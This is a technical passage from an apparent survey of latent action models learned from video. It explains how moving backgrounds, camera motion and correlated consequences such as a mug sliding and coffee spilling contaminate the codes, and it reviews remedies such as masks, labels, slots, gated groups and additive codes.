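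Some actions with distinct effects merge as well. Suppose a third action, a careless shove, sends the mug left or right with equal probability. The shove has the same results as tossing a coin to choose between the two reliable pushes, so its column in $T$ is the average of theirs. Schur's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the columns to be linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

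### Do the conditions hold for internet video?

Most internet video does not meet these conditions. A channel name may identify the person, but people film in their own kitchens with their own cameras. If Ana's shelf slopes to the left and Ben's to the right, the same action could produce both the 90% and the 20%. The theorem also relies on comparing what different people do from the same frame, and two household videos rarely share one.

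Lachapelle's assumption that results are certain fails as soon as leaves move or a passer-by appears. It would hold if every unpredictable event counted as part of the "action", but the theorem would then guarantee a code for combinations such as "mug left, passer-by enters", not for the wearer's action alone. The codebook would also have to be very large, since ten things that may or may not move make 1,024 combinations.

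Garrido and colleagues point out that "action" has no clear definition in internet video, where cars drive into the frame and fingers form chords on a guitar. When they measured how well each kind of code helped to predict the next frame, discrete codes from a codebook did little better than a model with no code, and far worse than continuous codes. So Lachapelle's explanation for the success of discrete codes probably applies only where there are few distinct actions, as in the Procgen games.

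Recordings of many named players in one video game come much closer to meeting the conditions. The rules are the same for everyone, there are few buttons, and every player may face the same opening screen. But pressing "right" and pressing nothing still look identical when the character is against a wall.

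## Moving backgrounds and camera motion in the code

The theory so far does not establish how much a moving background harms the codes a trained deep network produces. To measure this, researchers need video with known true commands and control over everything else that moves. The Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, offers both. Its bodies (a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a humanoid) move in front of natural video instead of a plain backdrop, while the camera shakes and their colours drift.

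### What the background does to LAPO

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* used 5,000 recordings of 1,000 steps for each body, with 60 background videos. The researchers chose the strongest distractions under which a policy trained with every action label still recovered most of the expert's performance. That policy's total reward in the simulator counts as a score of 1. A low score for a latent action model therefore reflects bad codes rather than a hard task.

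The researchers trained a policy on each model's codes in the usual way and used 2 to 128 labelled recordings to train the decoder. With LAPO's codes, the policy did worse than one trained to imitate the labelled recordings directly, without the unlabelled video.

A tight bottleneck did not protect the codes from distracting motion. When the researchers removed LAPO's quantization, the codes became much better on clean video but stayed almost as bad as before on distracting video. The researchers saw no sign that the codes copied the later frame. They suspect that a bottleneck can even make the problem worse by leaving room only for the background's motion.

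Their own model, LAOM, therefore has a very loose bottleneck. Its codes have 8,192 numbers instead of 128, and its two input frames can be up to ten steps apart. It predicts learned features of the later frame rather than pixels, and random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective stabilise the training. Together these changes cut the linear probe's error in predicting the command to about an eighth. The return improved much less. It doubled at best and ended only slightly above plain imitation of the labelled recordings. A code this large has room for both the command and the background, so a probe can find the command in it, but the policy has to predict the whole code, including the parts that describe the background.

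Using the decoder's labels earlier helped most. When the researchers added a label loss like the one in the linear model while LAOM was still training, the average score rose to 0.44 with 128 labelled recordings. The labels also made smaller codes usable. Shrinking the codes from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced LAOM's performance by 63% without labels and by 16% with them.

The main drawback of the remedy is that these labels came from the same bodies as the video. The researchers also trained on video of three bodies and took labels only from a fourth, which is closer to combining household video with robot recordings. Labels during training still helped, but the final policy did no better than one trained from scratch to imitate the fourth body's labelled recordings. For first-person video, they suggest tracking the wearer's hands and using their motion as a substitute label.

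### Masks instead of labels

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, replace the labels with outlines of the agent. Their method, MaskLAM, uses a pretrained segmentation model, SAM 2.1, which needs only a box around the body in the first frame to outline it in all the later ones. LAPO's prediction error then counts only inside the outline:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1} \rVert_1}\,\big\lVert M_{t+1} \odot (\hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

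The mask $M_{t+1}$ is 1 on the agent's pixels in the later frame and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the division adjusts for the size of the agent. Prediction errors in the background do not add to the loss, so describing the background in the code does not reduce it. Both networks still receive the whole frames, with the mask as an extra input.

On a milder version of the Distracting Control Suite, with four background videos, the probe's error was 0.51 of the command's variance with LAPO and 0.23 with MaskLAM. The policy's return was 8% of the expert's with LAPO and 36% with MaskLAM. LAOM with 128,000 labelled transitions had almost the same probe error as MaskLAM, 0.22, but reached 57% of the expert's return. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained on real commands degrade less when the policy gets into situations that aren't in the expert's recordings.

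On ten robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, MaskLAM reached 83% of the expert's success rate, compared with 78% for LAOM with labels and 64% for LAPO. The outlines don't need to be exact. When Fechner and colleagues grew or shrank them by up to three pixels, the probe error stayed below LAPO's.

The method assumes that what happens inside the outline depends mainly on the agent. A moving backdrop fits this assumption well, but the mug on the shelf and camera motion cause problems. If the outline covers only the wearer's hand, the loss excludes the mug's pixels, so recording how far the mug slid doesn't reduce it. Someone could add the mug to the outline, but they would have to know beforehand which objects matter, and Fechner and colleagues consider that impractical. When the wearer's head turns, the camera motion also moves the hand's pixels, so a code that records the turn still reduces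 the error inside the outline.

### Freezing the background

A probe can show whether a code contains the command, but not how much the rest of the code depends on the background. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by editing the frames. For each body in the Distracting Control Suite, they used 3,200 pairs of frames and the simulator's exact outline of the body.

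In one edit they froze the background, by copying the first frame's background into the second frame. The body still moves but almost nothing else does. They ran the edited pair through the inverse model and recorded how far the code had moved from its original value, as a mean squared distance $d_{\text{bg}}$. In the opposite edit they froze the body and let the background move, which gave $d_{\text{agent}}$. The background's share of the response is

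$$\frac{d_{\text{bg}}}{d_{\text{bg}} + d_{\text{agent}}}.$$

If freezing the background changes the code by 3 units and freezing the body changes it by 1, the background's share of the combined change is 0.75. For LAPO, the background's share is 0.76.

| Method | Extra information it needs | Background share | Action error, hopper | Return with 32 labelled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.76 | 16.55 | 0.10 |
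| LAOM | None | 0.40 | 2.70 | 0.18 |
| MaskLAM | Outlines, in training and in use | 0.19 | 2.41 | 0.21 |
| Agent-State LAM | A pretrained image encoder | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 labelled transitions | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The shares and returns are averages over the four bodies, and a return of 1 again matches that of imitation with every label. The action error is the squared error of a linear probe that predicts the command. Its scale differs between bodies, but on all four, LAPO has the highest error and Agent-State LAM, the new method from Xie and colleagues, has the lowest of any method trained without action labels.

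In the last two rows, LAOM with labels estimates the hopper's command better than Agent-State LAM does, although the background affects LAOM's codes almost three times as much. Labels ensure that the code contains the command, but they don't remove all other information.

Xie and colleagues also probed LAPO's codes for information about the background. They blanked out the body, divided the picture into an 8-by-8 grid, and recorded how much the brightness of each cell changed from one frame to the next. A linear probe on the codes recovered 79% of the variance in this pattern for the hopper, 52% for the cheetah, 44% for the walker and 40% for the humanoid. Much of the information in LAPO's code for a hop is therefore a coarse picture of how the background changed, as the principal-component result would predict when the background fills most of the frame.

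Even static scenery affects the codes. In another edit, Xie and colleagues kept all movement the same and replaced only the nearly motionless parts of the background with those from a different recording. LAPO's codes changed by 69% of the mean squared distance between the codes of two random transitions, LAOM's by 28% and Agent-State LAM's by 14%. LAPO therefore gives the same movement a quite different code when the background changes.

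### How Agent-State LAM keeps the body and drops the scenery

Xie and colleagues start from LAOM but compress each frame into 384 numbers instead of 12,288. The inverse model takes this compact state as input, and the forward model predicts it. Compression alone does not work, because a state that records only a motionless wall never changes, so the forward model can predict it perfectly by copying. On the hopper, the compact state alone gave an action error of 3.32, worse than LAOM's 2.70.

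A second loss therefore trains the state to identify its own frame among nearby frames from the same video. DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder with fixed weights, describes each small patch of every candidate frame. Each frame's score depends mostly on the patch that best matches the state, wherever it is in the picture. Describing a wall that appears in all the candidates doesn't help identify the right frame, but describing the bend of a leg can.

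Matching patches anywhere in the picture matters because a backdrop that only slides sideways still has a good match in the next frame. Xie and colleagues compared the two ways of matching on 64 recordings of the hopper. When they compared patches at the same position, the body changed more than the background in only 12 to 24 recordings, depending on the time between frames. When a patch could match anywhere, the body changed more in 58 or 59.

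This method needs neither action labels nor outlines, but it assumes that the agent's changes are the most distinctive ones in the video. A person walking past the shelf also changes pose from frame to frame, and nothing in the loss determines whose pose the state should keep. The experiments don't settle this, since each simulation has only one body to control. They show some tolerance for fast backgrounds. With the backdrop playing at 16 times its normal speed, the method's action error on the hopper rose only from 1.14 to 1.50, while LAOM's was 3.40.

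The same two changes also helped on real-robot data when Xie and colleagues added them to UniVLA, a latent action model with a codebook. On Bridge V2, a large collection of robot-arm recordings, the probe's error for gripper movement fell from 0.75 of the variance to 0.50. Training with the true commands brought it to 0.28. The error also fell on all five other robot datasets.

### Why the next frame leaks into the code

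Lee and colleagues prove that the plain LAPO loss makes some contamination unavoidable, at least in a linear model. They divide the scene into the agent's state $s$ and the exogenous state $\xi$, which is everything else, such as the position of a passer-by. In the later frame these become $s'$ and $\xi'$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the best possible model had a code with no information about $\xi'$. The forward model receives only the earlier frame and the code, so its prediction can't depend on where the passer-by ends up, and its error includes all the variance that this uncertainty causes in the part of the frame the code can influence. Now leave the forward model as it is and change only the inverse model, which does see the later frame, so that the code supplies the missing information. The loss falls by at least

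$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\xi'}(\Pi o' \mid s, \xi, a, s')\big] > 0,$$

where $\Pi$ picks out the part of the frame that the code can influence. The original model was therefore not the best one after all.

The strict inequality requires exogenous change to have some variance in every direction of the frame. The earlier example of the hand and the passer-by doesn't meet this condition because the two never share a pixel, so a code could track the hand alone. The condition is more plausible in real video, where lighting changes and camera shake affect nearly every pixel. But the theorem guarantees only that there is a leak, which may be very small.

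### Swapping the later frame

To look for the leak in a working system, Lee and colleagues tested the latent action model from LAPA on Bridge V2. Another dataset, OXE-AugE, contains doubles of such recordings, in which a simulated robot with a different body makes the same movement. Call the original frames $o$ and $o'$, and the double's frames $\tilde{o}$ and $\tilde{o}'$. The test has three steps:

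1. Infer a code from $o$ and $o'$, give it to the forward model together with $o$, and compare the prediction with $o'$. This is the ordinary use of the model.
2. Do the same with $\tilde{o}$ and $\tilde{o}'$, to see how well the model handles the simulated robots.
3. Infer a code from the mixed pair $o$ and $\tilde{o}'$, give it to the forward model together with $o$, and compare the prediction with both later frames.

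If the code had described only the movement, the prediction in the third step would have shown the original robot after its move, but the predicted robot looked more like the double.

Lee and colleagues measured the resemblance by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{p^2}{\text{mean squared error}},$$

where $p$ is the largest value a pixel can have. A higher figure means a closer match. A drop of 10 dB corresponds to ten times the squared error, and a drop of 3 dB to about twice.

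The prediction from the mixed pair scored 7.3 dB lower against the original robot's later frame than the prediction in step 1, or more than five times the squared error. It scored only 1.9 dB lower against the double's later frame than the prediction in step 2, or about one and a half times the squared error. The simulated robots lowered the model's score by 1.4 dB between steps 1 and 2, so their unfamiliar look can't explain the 7.3 dB drop.

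The test has two weaknesses as evidence about moving backgrounds. It changes the robot's body rather than the scene behind it. Also, robots don't change bodies between frames in ordinary video, so the mixed pair contains a large visible change that a latent action model should arguably record. LAPA's codes can evidently carry the look of the later frame when that look changes, but the test doesn't measure how much of it they carry in ordinary clips.

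### Robust features and robust targets

Lee and colleagues also explain why some common remedies work. They write the average size of the exogenous change $\varepsilon$ as a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 \mid s'\big] = P(\xi' \neq \xi \mid s') \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(s', \xi') - h(s', \xi) \rVert^2 \mid s',\, \xi' \neq \xi\big].$$

Here $h$ turns the state of the scene into the pixels or features the model works with. The first factor is how often the surroundings change, which depends on the video. The second is how strongly the features respond to those changes, which is smaller for an encoder that responds weakly to backgrounds.

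The other remedy is an auxiliary target, an extra quantity $y$ that a linear map $W$ has to predict from the code during training. Suppose the same movement happens in two different surroundings, with codes $z$ and $\tilde{z}$, and that the target differs between them by at most $\eta$ in squared distance. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert W(z - \tilde{z}) \rVert^2 \le 6\,\mathcal{L}_y + 3\eta,$$

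where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the error in predicting the target. If both codes predict their targets well and the targets are nearly equal, the two predictions must be nearly equal too. For true commands $\eta$ is zero.

The bound covers only the part of the code that $W$ uses. It covers the whole code only if the target has at least as many numbers as the code. LAOM's code has 8,192 numbers, far more than the number of joints to control in any of the simulated bodies, so the rest of the code can describe the background. This fits the share of 0.25 that Xie and colleagues measured for LAOM with labels.

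Optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved, is an easy-to-obtain substitute for commands, but it is robust only if the surroundings stand still, because otherwise it measures their movement as well. Lee and colleagues count it among the robust targets, and it worked in their test on the cheetah, where they varied the colours and the camera but added no background video. Flow raised the return from 0.05 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 for action labels. Xie and colleagues tested flow on the hopper with moving backdrops. Adding flow for the whole frame to LAOM raised its action error from 2.70 to 12.33, while using only the flow inside the body's outline lowered it to 2.46, so flow also needs masks when the background moves.

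Pretrained features have a similar limit. Xie and colleagues used a linear probe to try to predict the command from the change in V-JEPA 2's features between two frames. The probe could not predict the command at all in the Distracting Control Suite, where the background video fills most of the picture. On three sets of real robot recordings, it recovered between 24% and 71% of the variance in the arm's movement.

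Lee and colleagues then trained LAPA's latent action model from scratch on Bridge V2 with each remedy and repeated the swap test. One remedy used pairs of recordings that show the same movement in different surroundings. The model infers the code from one recording and has to predict the later frame of the other.

| Training | Error for arm displacement | Match with the swapped frame minus match with the true one |
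|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.42 | +0.69 dB |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.36 dB |
| With paired recordings | 0.36 | −3.18 dB |
| With action labels | 0.12 | −3.95 dB |

A positive number in the last column means that the prediction looked more like the swapped frame. All three remedies made it negative, by similar amounts. They differed much more in the error when recovering the arm's displacement from the code, and only action labels brought that error close to zero. Stopping the leak frees capacity in the code but doesn't ensure that the code records the action.

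### Codes tied to the camera

Internet video, unlike robot recordings, doesn't show the same kind of body throughout, and the camera may be anywhere. Garrido and colleagues tested what codes represent under these conditions by inferring them from one clip and applying them to another.

When codes from a clip of one man walking were applied to a clip of two people, only the person nearest to the walker's position in the picture began to move. In a second test, the codes of a man moving left made a flying ball stop and go left. The codes seem to describe something like "whatever is at this place in the picture moves left". Nothing in them ties the movement to a person or a body part, which is why they transfer to a ball.

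Such codes could work by copying the later frame, as the swap test might suggest. Garrido and colleagues checked this by joining the beginning of one video to the end of another. At the cut, only a code that holds the whole new scene can give a good prediction. The prediction error, measured as perceptual difference, more than doubled for nearly every type of code, for example from 0.21 to 0.54 for their high-capacity noisy codes. Some traces of the new scene still came through, in very poor quality. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because a new robot body in an unchanged scene is much less to encode than a whole new scene, and because LAPA predicts pixels while Garrido and colleagues predict features.

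Codes tied to positions in the picture are awkward for control because the same command can correspond to different codes. A robot command such as "move the gripper 5 centimetres forward" may produce movement to the left in one camera's picture and to the right in another's. Garrido and colleagues found that when the controller that converts commands into codes received only the command, it produced a code for no movement, presumably because this was the best compromise between codes that point in different directions. The controller worked once it also received features of the preceding frames, which contain information about the camera's placement. This approach requires recordings with known commands, which they took from one robot dataset and one navigation dataset.

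First-person video adds a camera that moves with the wearer's head. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a latent action model on 23,300 hours of this video, using codes of 32 numbers. To test what the codes represent, they replaced a target clip's code with one from a donor clip and compared the frames predicted from each. In the three examples they show, the layout of the target scene stayed mostly the same, while the motion of the hand and object relative to the camera changed in the direction of the donor's movement. Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence, and the test doesn't separate hand movement from head movement, since either can cause motion relative to the camera.

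Xiang and colleagues deal with head motion mainly by filtering the video used to train the policy. They trained the latent action model on the whole collection, but trained the policy only on clips that visibly show objects being handled and have no extreme camera motion. The filter also removed clips with blur, hidden hands or long pauses, and kept about 5,100 of the 13,300 eligible hours. After training on 5,000 hours of this video and then 250 hours of labelled robot recordings, the policy succeeded in 85% of trials on three real-robot tasks, compared with 55% without the video. So codes relative to the camera are useful for training a robot, given enough robot data to translate them. Xiang and colleagues still expect the method to fail on video in which camera motion causes most of the visible change. Ding and colleagues give the forward model the measured head motion, which could make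 such video usable, but only if the camera's movement was recorded.

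## Several consequences in one code

Even with no passer-by and a fixed camera, the consequences of an action would not each get their own code. When the wearer slides a full mug along the shelf, the push both moves the mug and spills coffee. If these two changes nearly always occur together, a single number can describe both, and using it gives a lower training loss than coding either change alone.

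### A slide and a spill

Let $m$ be how far the mug slides and $s$ how much coffee spills, each positive to the right and negative to the left. Scale both to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that their correlation is 0.9. (It is below 1 because a smooth push spills less than a jerky one.) The variances and the covariance form the matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

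Its eigenvalues are the variances along the two principal components. They are 1.9 for the direction in which slide and spill grow together, and 0.1 for the direction in which one grows as the other shrinks. In the linear model, a one-number code keeps the larger component:

$$z = \frac{m + s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This code captures 1.9 of the total variance of 2, or 95%. The forward model's best prediction from it is $(m+s)/2$ for both the slide and the spill, so no value of the code can represent a slide without a spill.

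The code could instead record only the slide. The forward model could then predict the slide perfectly and estimate the spill as $0.9m$, leaving an error of $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. The merged code leaves an error of 0.1, so minimizing the error selects the merged code. A second number in the code could remove that last 0.1, but if the video also showed a passer-by with a variance of 0.25, the second number would encode the passer-by instead, because that would reduce the error more.

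A noisy code has the same problem. If the prediction noise has variance 1, a linear model drops every component whose variance is below the penalty weight $\beta$, so the code merges the slide and the spill for any $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1.9.

Linear probes would not reveal the merger. Probes for the slide and the spill would each recover 95% of their target's variance, so a researcher could reasonably conclude that the code contains both, even though the code does not distinguish them.

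The trouble starts when the mug is emptier or fuller than in training:

| Mug | True slide | True spill | Code | Predicted slide | Predicted spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As full as in training | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| As full as in training, shorter push | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fuller than in training | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The empty mug slides the full distance but gets the code of a half-length slide with half a spill. A decoder fitted to the usual mugs would turn this code into a push that is too weak. The predicted slide for the fuller mug is too long, and the predicted spill is too small. A monitor that blocks codes above 1 to prevent spills would stop an empty mug from sliding a distance of 2. It would also allow the fuller mug to slide 0.4 and spill 0.8, because that code is 0.85.

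A deep forward model could do better because it takes the earlier frame as input and could learn that an empty mug spills nothing, but only from video in which the coffee level varies. Kim (2026) makes the general point in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a model trained only to predict observed transitions can learn which events go together without learning what would happen under a different action.

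### Three kinds of bundling

The slide and the spill are two consequences of one push. A code can also merge the simultaneous acts of several agents or hands. If the two frames are far apart, as they can be in LAPA and LAOM, it can merge successive events too.

| What one code merges | Example at the shelf | Video that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of one action that usually occur together | The mug slides and coffee spills | Clips in which one happens without the other |
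| Simultaneous acts of several agents or hands | One hand slides the mug while the other steadies a plate | Clips in which the hands move independently |
| Successive events between two frames | The hand reaches, pushes and lets go | The frames in between |

Researchers have mostly worked on simultaneous acts and successive events.

### One code for each moving thing

If each of $K$ agents can take $|A|$ actions, a single code for the whole scene must distinguish $|A|^K$ combinations, or 4,096 for four agents with eight actions each. *Factored Latent Action World Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by giving each agent its own code. Its model, FLAM, first divides a frame's features into $K$ slots, short vectors that compete to represent different parts of the scene. A shared inverse dynamics model then infers a code for each slot, and a shared forward dynamics model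 predicts each slot's next value. In this example, FLAM therefore has to learn only eight actions, which any agent can take.

Earlier models learned to find objects by their appearance and added codes afterwards. FLAM trains the slots and the codes together on the prediction loss, so what it treats as one object depends on how things move. Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world with four agents, two of which always moved identically. They gave FLAM three slots, and it consistently put the two matching agents into one slot, although they stood in different places. This repeats the correlation example with agents instead of consequences, since FLAM merges things that always move alike. Wang and colleagues expect that more slots would let the model separate such agents.

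When all four agents moved independently and FLAM had four slots, each slot mostly described a single agent. FLAM's disentanglement score, which is 1 when no slot mixes agents, was 0.91. The two object-based comparison models scored 0.81 and 0.85, and random vectors scored 0.32.

Separate codes also improved prediction. Wang and colleagues inferred codes from unseen video and had each model use them to predict ten frames, with the total code size kept equal. In the grid world, FLAM reached 56.5 dB, which is as good as its image decoder allows, while Genie's single code reached 33.9 dB. On real driving video, FLAM reached 19.7 dB and Genie 16.0 dB. With 10,000 labelled frames to translate the codes into commands, a policy trained on FLAM's codes scored 8.8 in the game Bigfish, while a policy that only imitated the labelled frames scored 3.6. With 1,000 labelled frames, the gain was small in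 Bigfish and absent in the game Starpilot.

FLAM's design suits cars at a junction better than a hand pushing a mug. The forward model predicts each slot from the current values of all slots but only that slot's own code. If the hand and the mug have separate slots, the prediction for the mug depends on where the hand is now but not on the hand's code, so the mug needs its own code, as though it had moved itself. The push and the slide then have separate codes, but nothing in those codes records that the push caused the slide.

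Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which both networks receive all the slots and the forward model receives all the codes. It predicted about as well but tended to put several agents into one slot, so good prediction doesn't show that the codes are separate.

Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, use slots to remove distractions rather than to describe several agents. A pretrained model splits the video into objects, and a probe picks the slots that best predict the true commands. Training LAPO on only those slots closed up to about half of its gap to imitation learning with every action labeled. Selecting slots this way requires some action labels and removes only whole objects, so coffee that spills over the rim of a mug would probably remain as part of the mug's slot.

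### Pieces smaller than objects

Nam and colleagues argue that objects are not always the right unit, since a change can happen inside an object or across several. Their method builds codes from changes in small patches of the picture:

1. Extract the edges in both frames and subtract one edge picture from the other, which removes most of what stood still.
2. Cut the result into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and replace each patch with the nearest entry in a small codebook. Entries come to represent patterns such as a shifting edge.
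3. Train the codebook by reconstructing the edge difference. The decoder also sees the current frame, so the entries have less need to describe appearance.
4. Freeze the codebook and train a second network to combine the 196 patch entries and the current frame into a code of 256 numbers. The code has to predict the later frame, either as pixels or as DINOv2 features.

To test whether the entries describe reusable pieces of motion, Nam and colleagues trained the codebook on video of the simulated walker and applied it unchanged to the cheetah. They compared it with a model that encodes the whole change in a single global code of similar capacity. The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose from the walker to the cheetah. The acceleration input uses three frames and shows how the motion changes.

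| Input | Model | Error on walker | Error on cheetah | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change between two frames | Patch codebook | 0.037 | 0.055 | 49% |
| Change between two frames | Single global code | 0.048 | 0.080 | 65% |
| Acceleration | Patch codebook | 0.142 | 0.171 | 20% |
| Acceleration | Single global code | 0.172 | 0.271 | 58% |

Patch entries therefore transfer better to a body of a different shape, particularly when they describe acceleration. Images reconstructed from the single code often resembled the starting frame instead of showing the movement.

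The results for control are more mixed. With 32 labelled recordings, the best version of the method had an average return of 43.8 on the cheetah, against 13.6 for LAPO with a code of the same size. FLAM's return was 40.5, and its difference from the method is well within the spread between runs. On the walker, all of these methods had returns between 24 and 30. With 128 labelled recordings, the method's best return on the walker rose to 39.0, while LAPO's stayed at 25.1.

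The comparison lacks a single-code model that predicts DINOv2 features, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from splitting the change into pieces. The DINOv2 features account for a large part of the gain, since the version that predicts pixels earned only 20.5 on the cheetah. Adding patch codes to plain LAPO did not help.

The last step of the method merges the pieces again because a policy receives one list of 256 numbers. Nam and colleagues don't claim that the pieces match the true causes of the change, and they rely on later training with action labels to give the pieces meaning. The pieces also depend on the patch size, and the researchers tested only one. A very small patch may show too little of an edge to tell a shift from a rotation, while a large one may contain both the mug's rim and the coffee running over it.

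### Groups that can change separately

*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into four groups of 32 numbers. Each group has its own noisy bottleneck, so training penalizes the information in each group separately. Each group also has a gate, a mask over the picture that determines where the group can directly influence the predicted frame. The gates start closed, and training opens them where this improves the prediction. Further penalties keep the groups at right angles to one another, the gates small, and unused groups near zero. *GDLAM* reserves one group for slowly changing appearance.

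To test the separation, Yang and colleagues added noise to one group at a time and measured how much the prediction changed inside each group's gate. The change was 0.91 times the size of the original prediction inside the altered group's own gate and averaged 0.05 inside the others. Replacing the group with one from another clip gave nearly the same results.

They report 0.68 and 0.24 for the best earlier model, but this comparison means little because that model has no groups or gates. They instead cut its code in half and assigned each half to a fixed half of the image. Removing parts of GDLAM gives a better comparison. Without the penalty that keeps the groups at right angles, the influence on other gates rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

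The measurement shows that the groups control different regions, but not whether the code separates two changes within one region. A group whose gate covers the mug could merge the slide and the spill and still score perfectly. Yang and colleagues also scored how neatly the code divides up the robot's commands (six for the arm's movement and rotation, one for the gripper). GDLAM reached 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier model. This test doesn't cover the spill either, because a spill is not a command.

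Robots performed better with the grouped codes. In two simulated benchmarks, policies pretrained on them succeeded 66.7% and 94.4% of the time, compared with 57.3% and 92.4% for the best alternative. On eight desk-tidying tasks with a real two-armed robot, the success rate was 53.1%, compared with 48.8% with DreamDojo's codes and 43.1% with no codes. Each task had 20 trials, so the lead over DreamDojo was seven successes in 160 trials.

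Yang and colleagues set the number of groups by hand. Four groups separated the commands better than two, and slightly better than eight. Training assigns a meaning only to the group for slow appearance, and Yang and colleagues say that the groups may not match concepts a person would recognise.

### Codes that add up over time

When the gap between frames is long, one code covers several events. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI*, require the code for a long movement to equal the sum of the codes for its parts. If $z_{ij}$ is the code for the change from frame $i$ to frame $j$, then

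$$z_{ik} = z_{ij} + z_{jk}.$$

Their model, AC-LAM, learns this through the forward dynamics model, which has to predict frame $k$ from frame $i$ and the sum of the two shorter codes. Translations of a robot's hand add up in this way, and small rotations nearly do. Wei and colleagues therefore keep the three frames within 3 seconds for robots and 2 seconds for people, and exclude large rotations from the robot data.

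Setting $j = i$ gives $z_{ii} = 0$, so the code for no change is zero. Setting $k = i$ gives $z_{ji} = -z_{ij}$, so the codes for a movement and its reverse cancel. On Bridge V2, Wei and colleagues added the code for each movement to the code for its reverse and divided the average length of the sum by the average length of a code. The result is 0 if the two codes cancel and 2 if they are identical. It was 0.27 for AC-LAM and 1.79 for LAPA, so LAPA's codes for a movement and its reverse are closer to identical than to opposite. The length of AC-LAM's code was also more strongly correlated with how far the robot had moved, although the correlation was only 0.41.

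In pick tasks with a real robot arm, a policy trained with AC-LAM's codes succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for villa-X, the design that AC-LAM extends, and 33% for a policy trained without latent action codes. With unfamiliar objects on the table, the success rates were 53%, 20% and 27%, respectively.

Additivity makes the codes for successive movements consistent, but it doesn't separate simultaneous consequences. Any code of the form

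$$z_{ij} = \phi(o_j) - \phi(o_i)$$

satisfies the rule exactly, whatever the function $\phi$ measures. It could be the mug's position, the amount of coffee on the shelf, or the sum of the two. The merged code from the correlation example would therefore pass.

An additive code also records only the net change. If the wearer pushes the mug ten centimetres to the right and pulls it back, the code for the whole sequence is zero. If coffee spills during this, the code records the spill but neither of the movements that caused it. Recovering the order of events requires the codes for the shorter steps.

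### When merging is an advantage

A code is arguably supposed to merge consequences. Walking forward in a game changes nearly every pixel, and a useful code represents all those changes as "forward". *OneLA* (2026), a latent action model trained on games, navigation, driving and robot video, shows how well this can work. Its code has 32 numbers, each scaling a learned direction of change at right angles to the others. Linear probes identified the player's actions in a game with a score of 67.1 out of 100 using all 32 numbers, and 65.3 using only one number for each action. Single numbers therefore corresponded closely to actions whose effects fill the screen, even though training had assigned no meaning to any direction.

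*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (Kim, Pinto and Kim, 2026) deliberately merges codes. As Nam and colleagues describe it, the system groups the codes of successive short steps into longer skills, to capture structure that a single step doesn't show.

In the correlation example, too, the merged code loses only 5% of the variance as long as mugs stay as full as they were in training. A policy that moves such mugs doesn't need a separate number for the spill. Separate codes would use capacity and give the decoder more to learn from its few action labels. FLAM's single slot for two agents that always move alike is efficient for the same reason.

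This defence works only if the consequences keep occurring together, which is doubtful in the main use of latent action codes. Engineers train the codes on human video and then use them on robots, which push at different speeds and grip differently. A robot that slides a mug more slowly than a person does spills less, so the relation between sliding and spilling changes even with the same mug and kitchen. The OneLA paper gives a similar example from navigation, where a "forward" command produces no motion if an obstacle is in the way.

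The defence also depends on nobody wanting one consequence without the other. With a merged code, a policy cannot select a slide without a spill, and a monitor cannot block the spill alone, because the code discards the 5% of the variance that distinguishes the two.

### Wanted and unwanted consequences

FLAM separates things that move independently, GDLAM separates regions of the picture, Nam and colleagues separate local patterns of motion, and AC-LAM relates the parts of a movement in time. None of these methods separates consequences by whether the agent intended them. The slide and the spill might be encoded in different patches or slots, but so might the left and right edges of the mug. The video frames don't mark which changes were intended and which were accidental.

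Training the code to predict action labels doesn't supply the missing information either. One push caused both the slide and the spill, so a code that merges them can still predict the push.

Two related methods use recorded actions and divide the scene by its relevance to a task. *CausalWAM* (2026) looks for the features of a scene that cause a demonstrator's actions by limiting how many features each part of the action may depend on. Without this limit, the action could depend on features mixed with irrelevant information, such as a tablecloth's appearance, and still fit the demonstrations equally well. However, the method separates only the causes of an action, not its consequences.

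*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating consequences by their value. It re-encodes each frame as four groups, according to whether the agent can control what they represent and whether it matters for the reward, which the agent tries to maximise. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and only the two reward-relevant groups help to predict the reward. When Jha and colleagues changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change stayed out of the reward-relevant groups. Planning scores also rose, from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on altered versions of them, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

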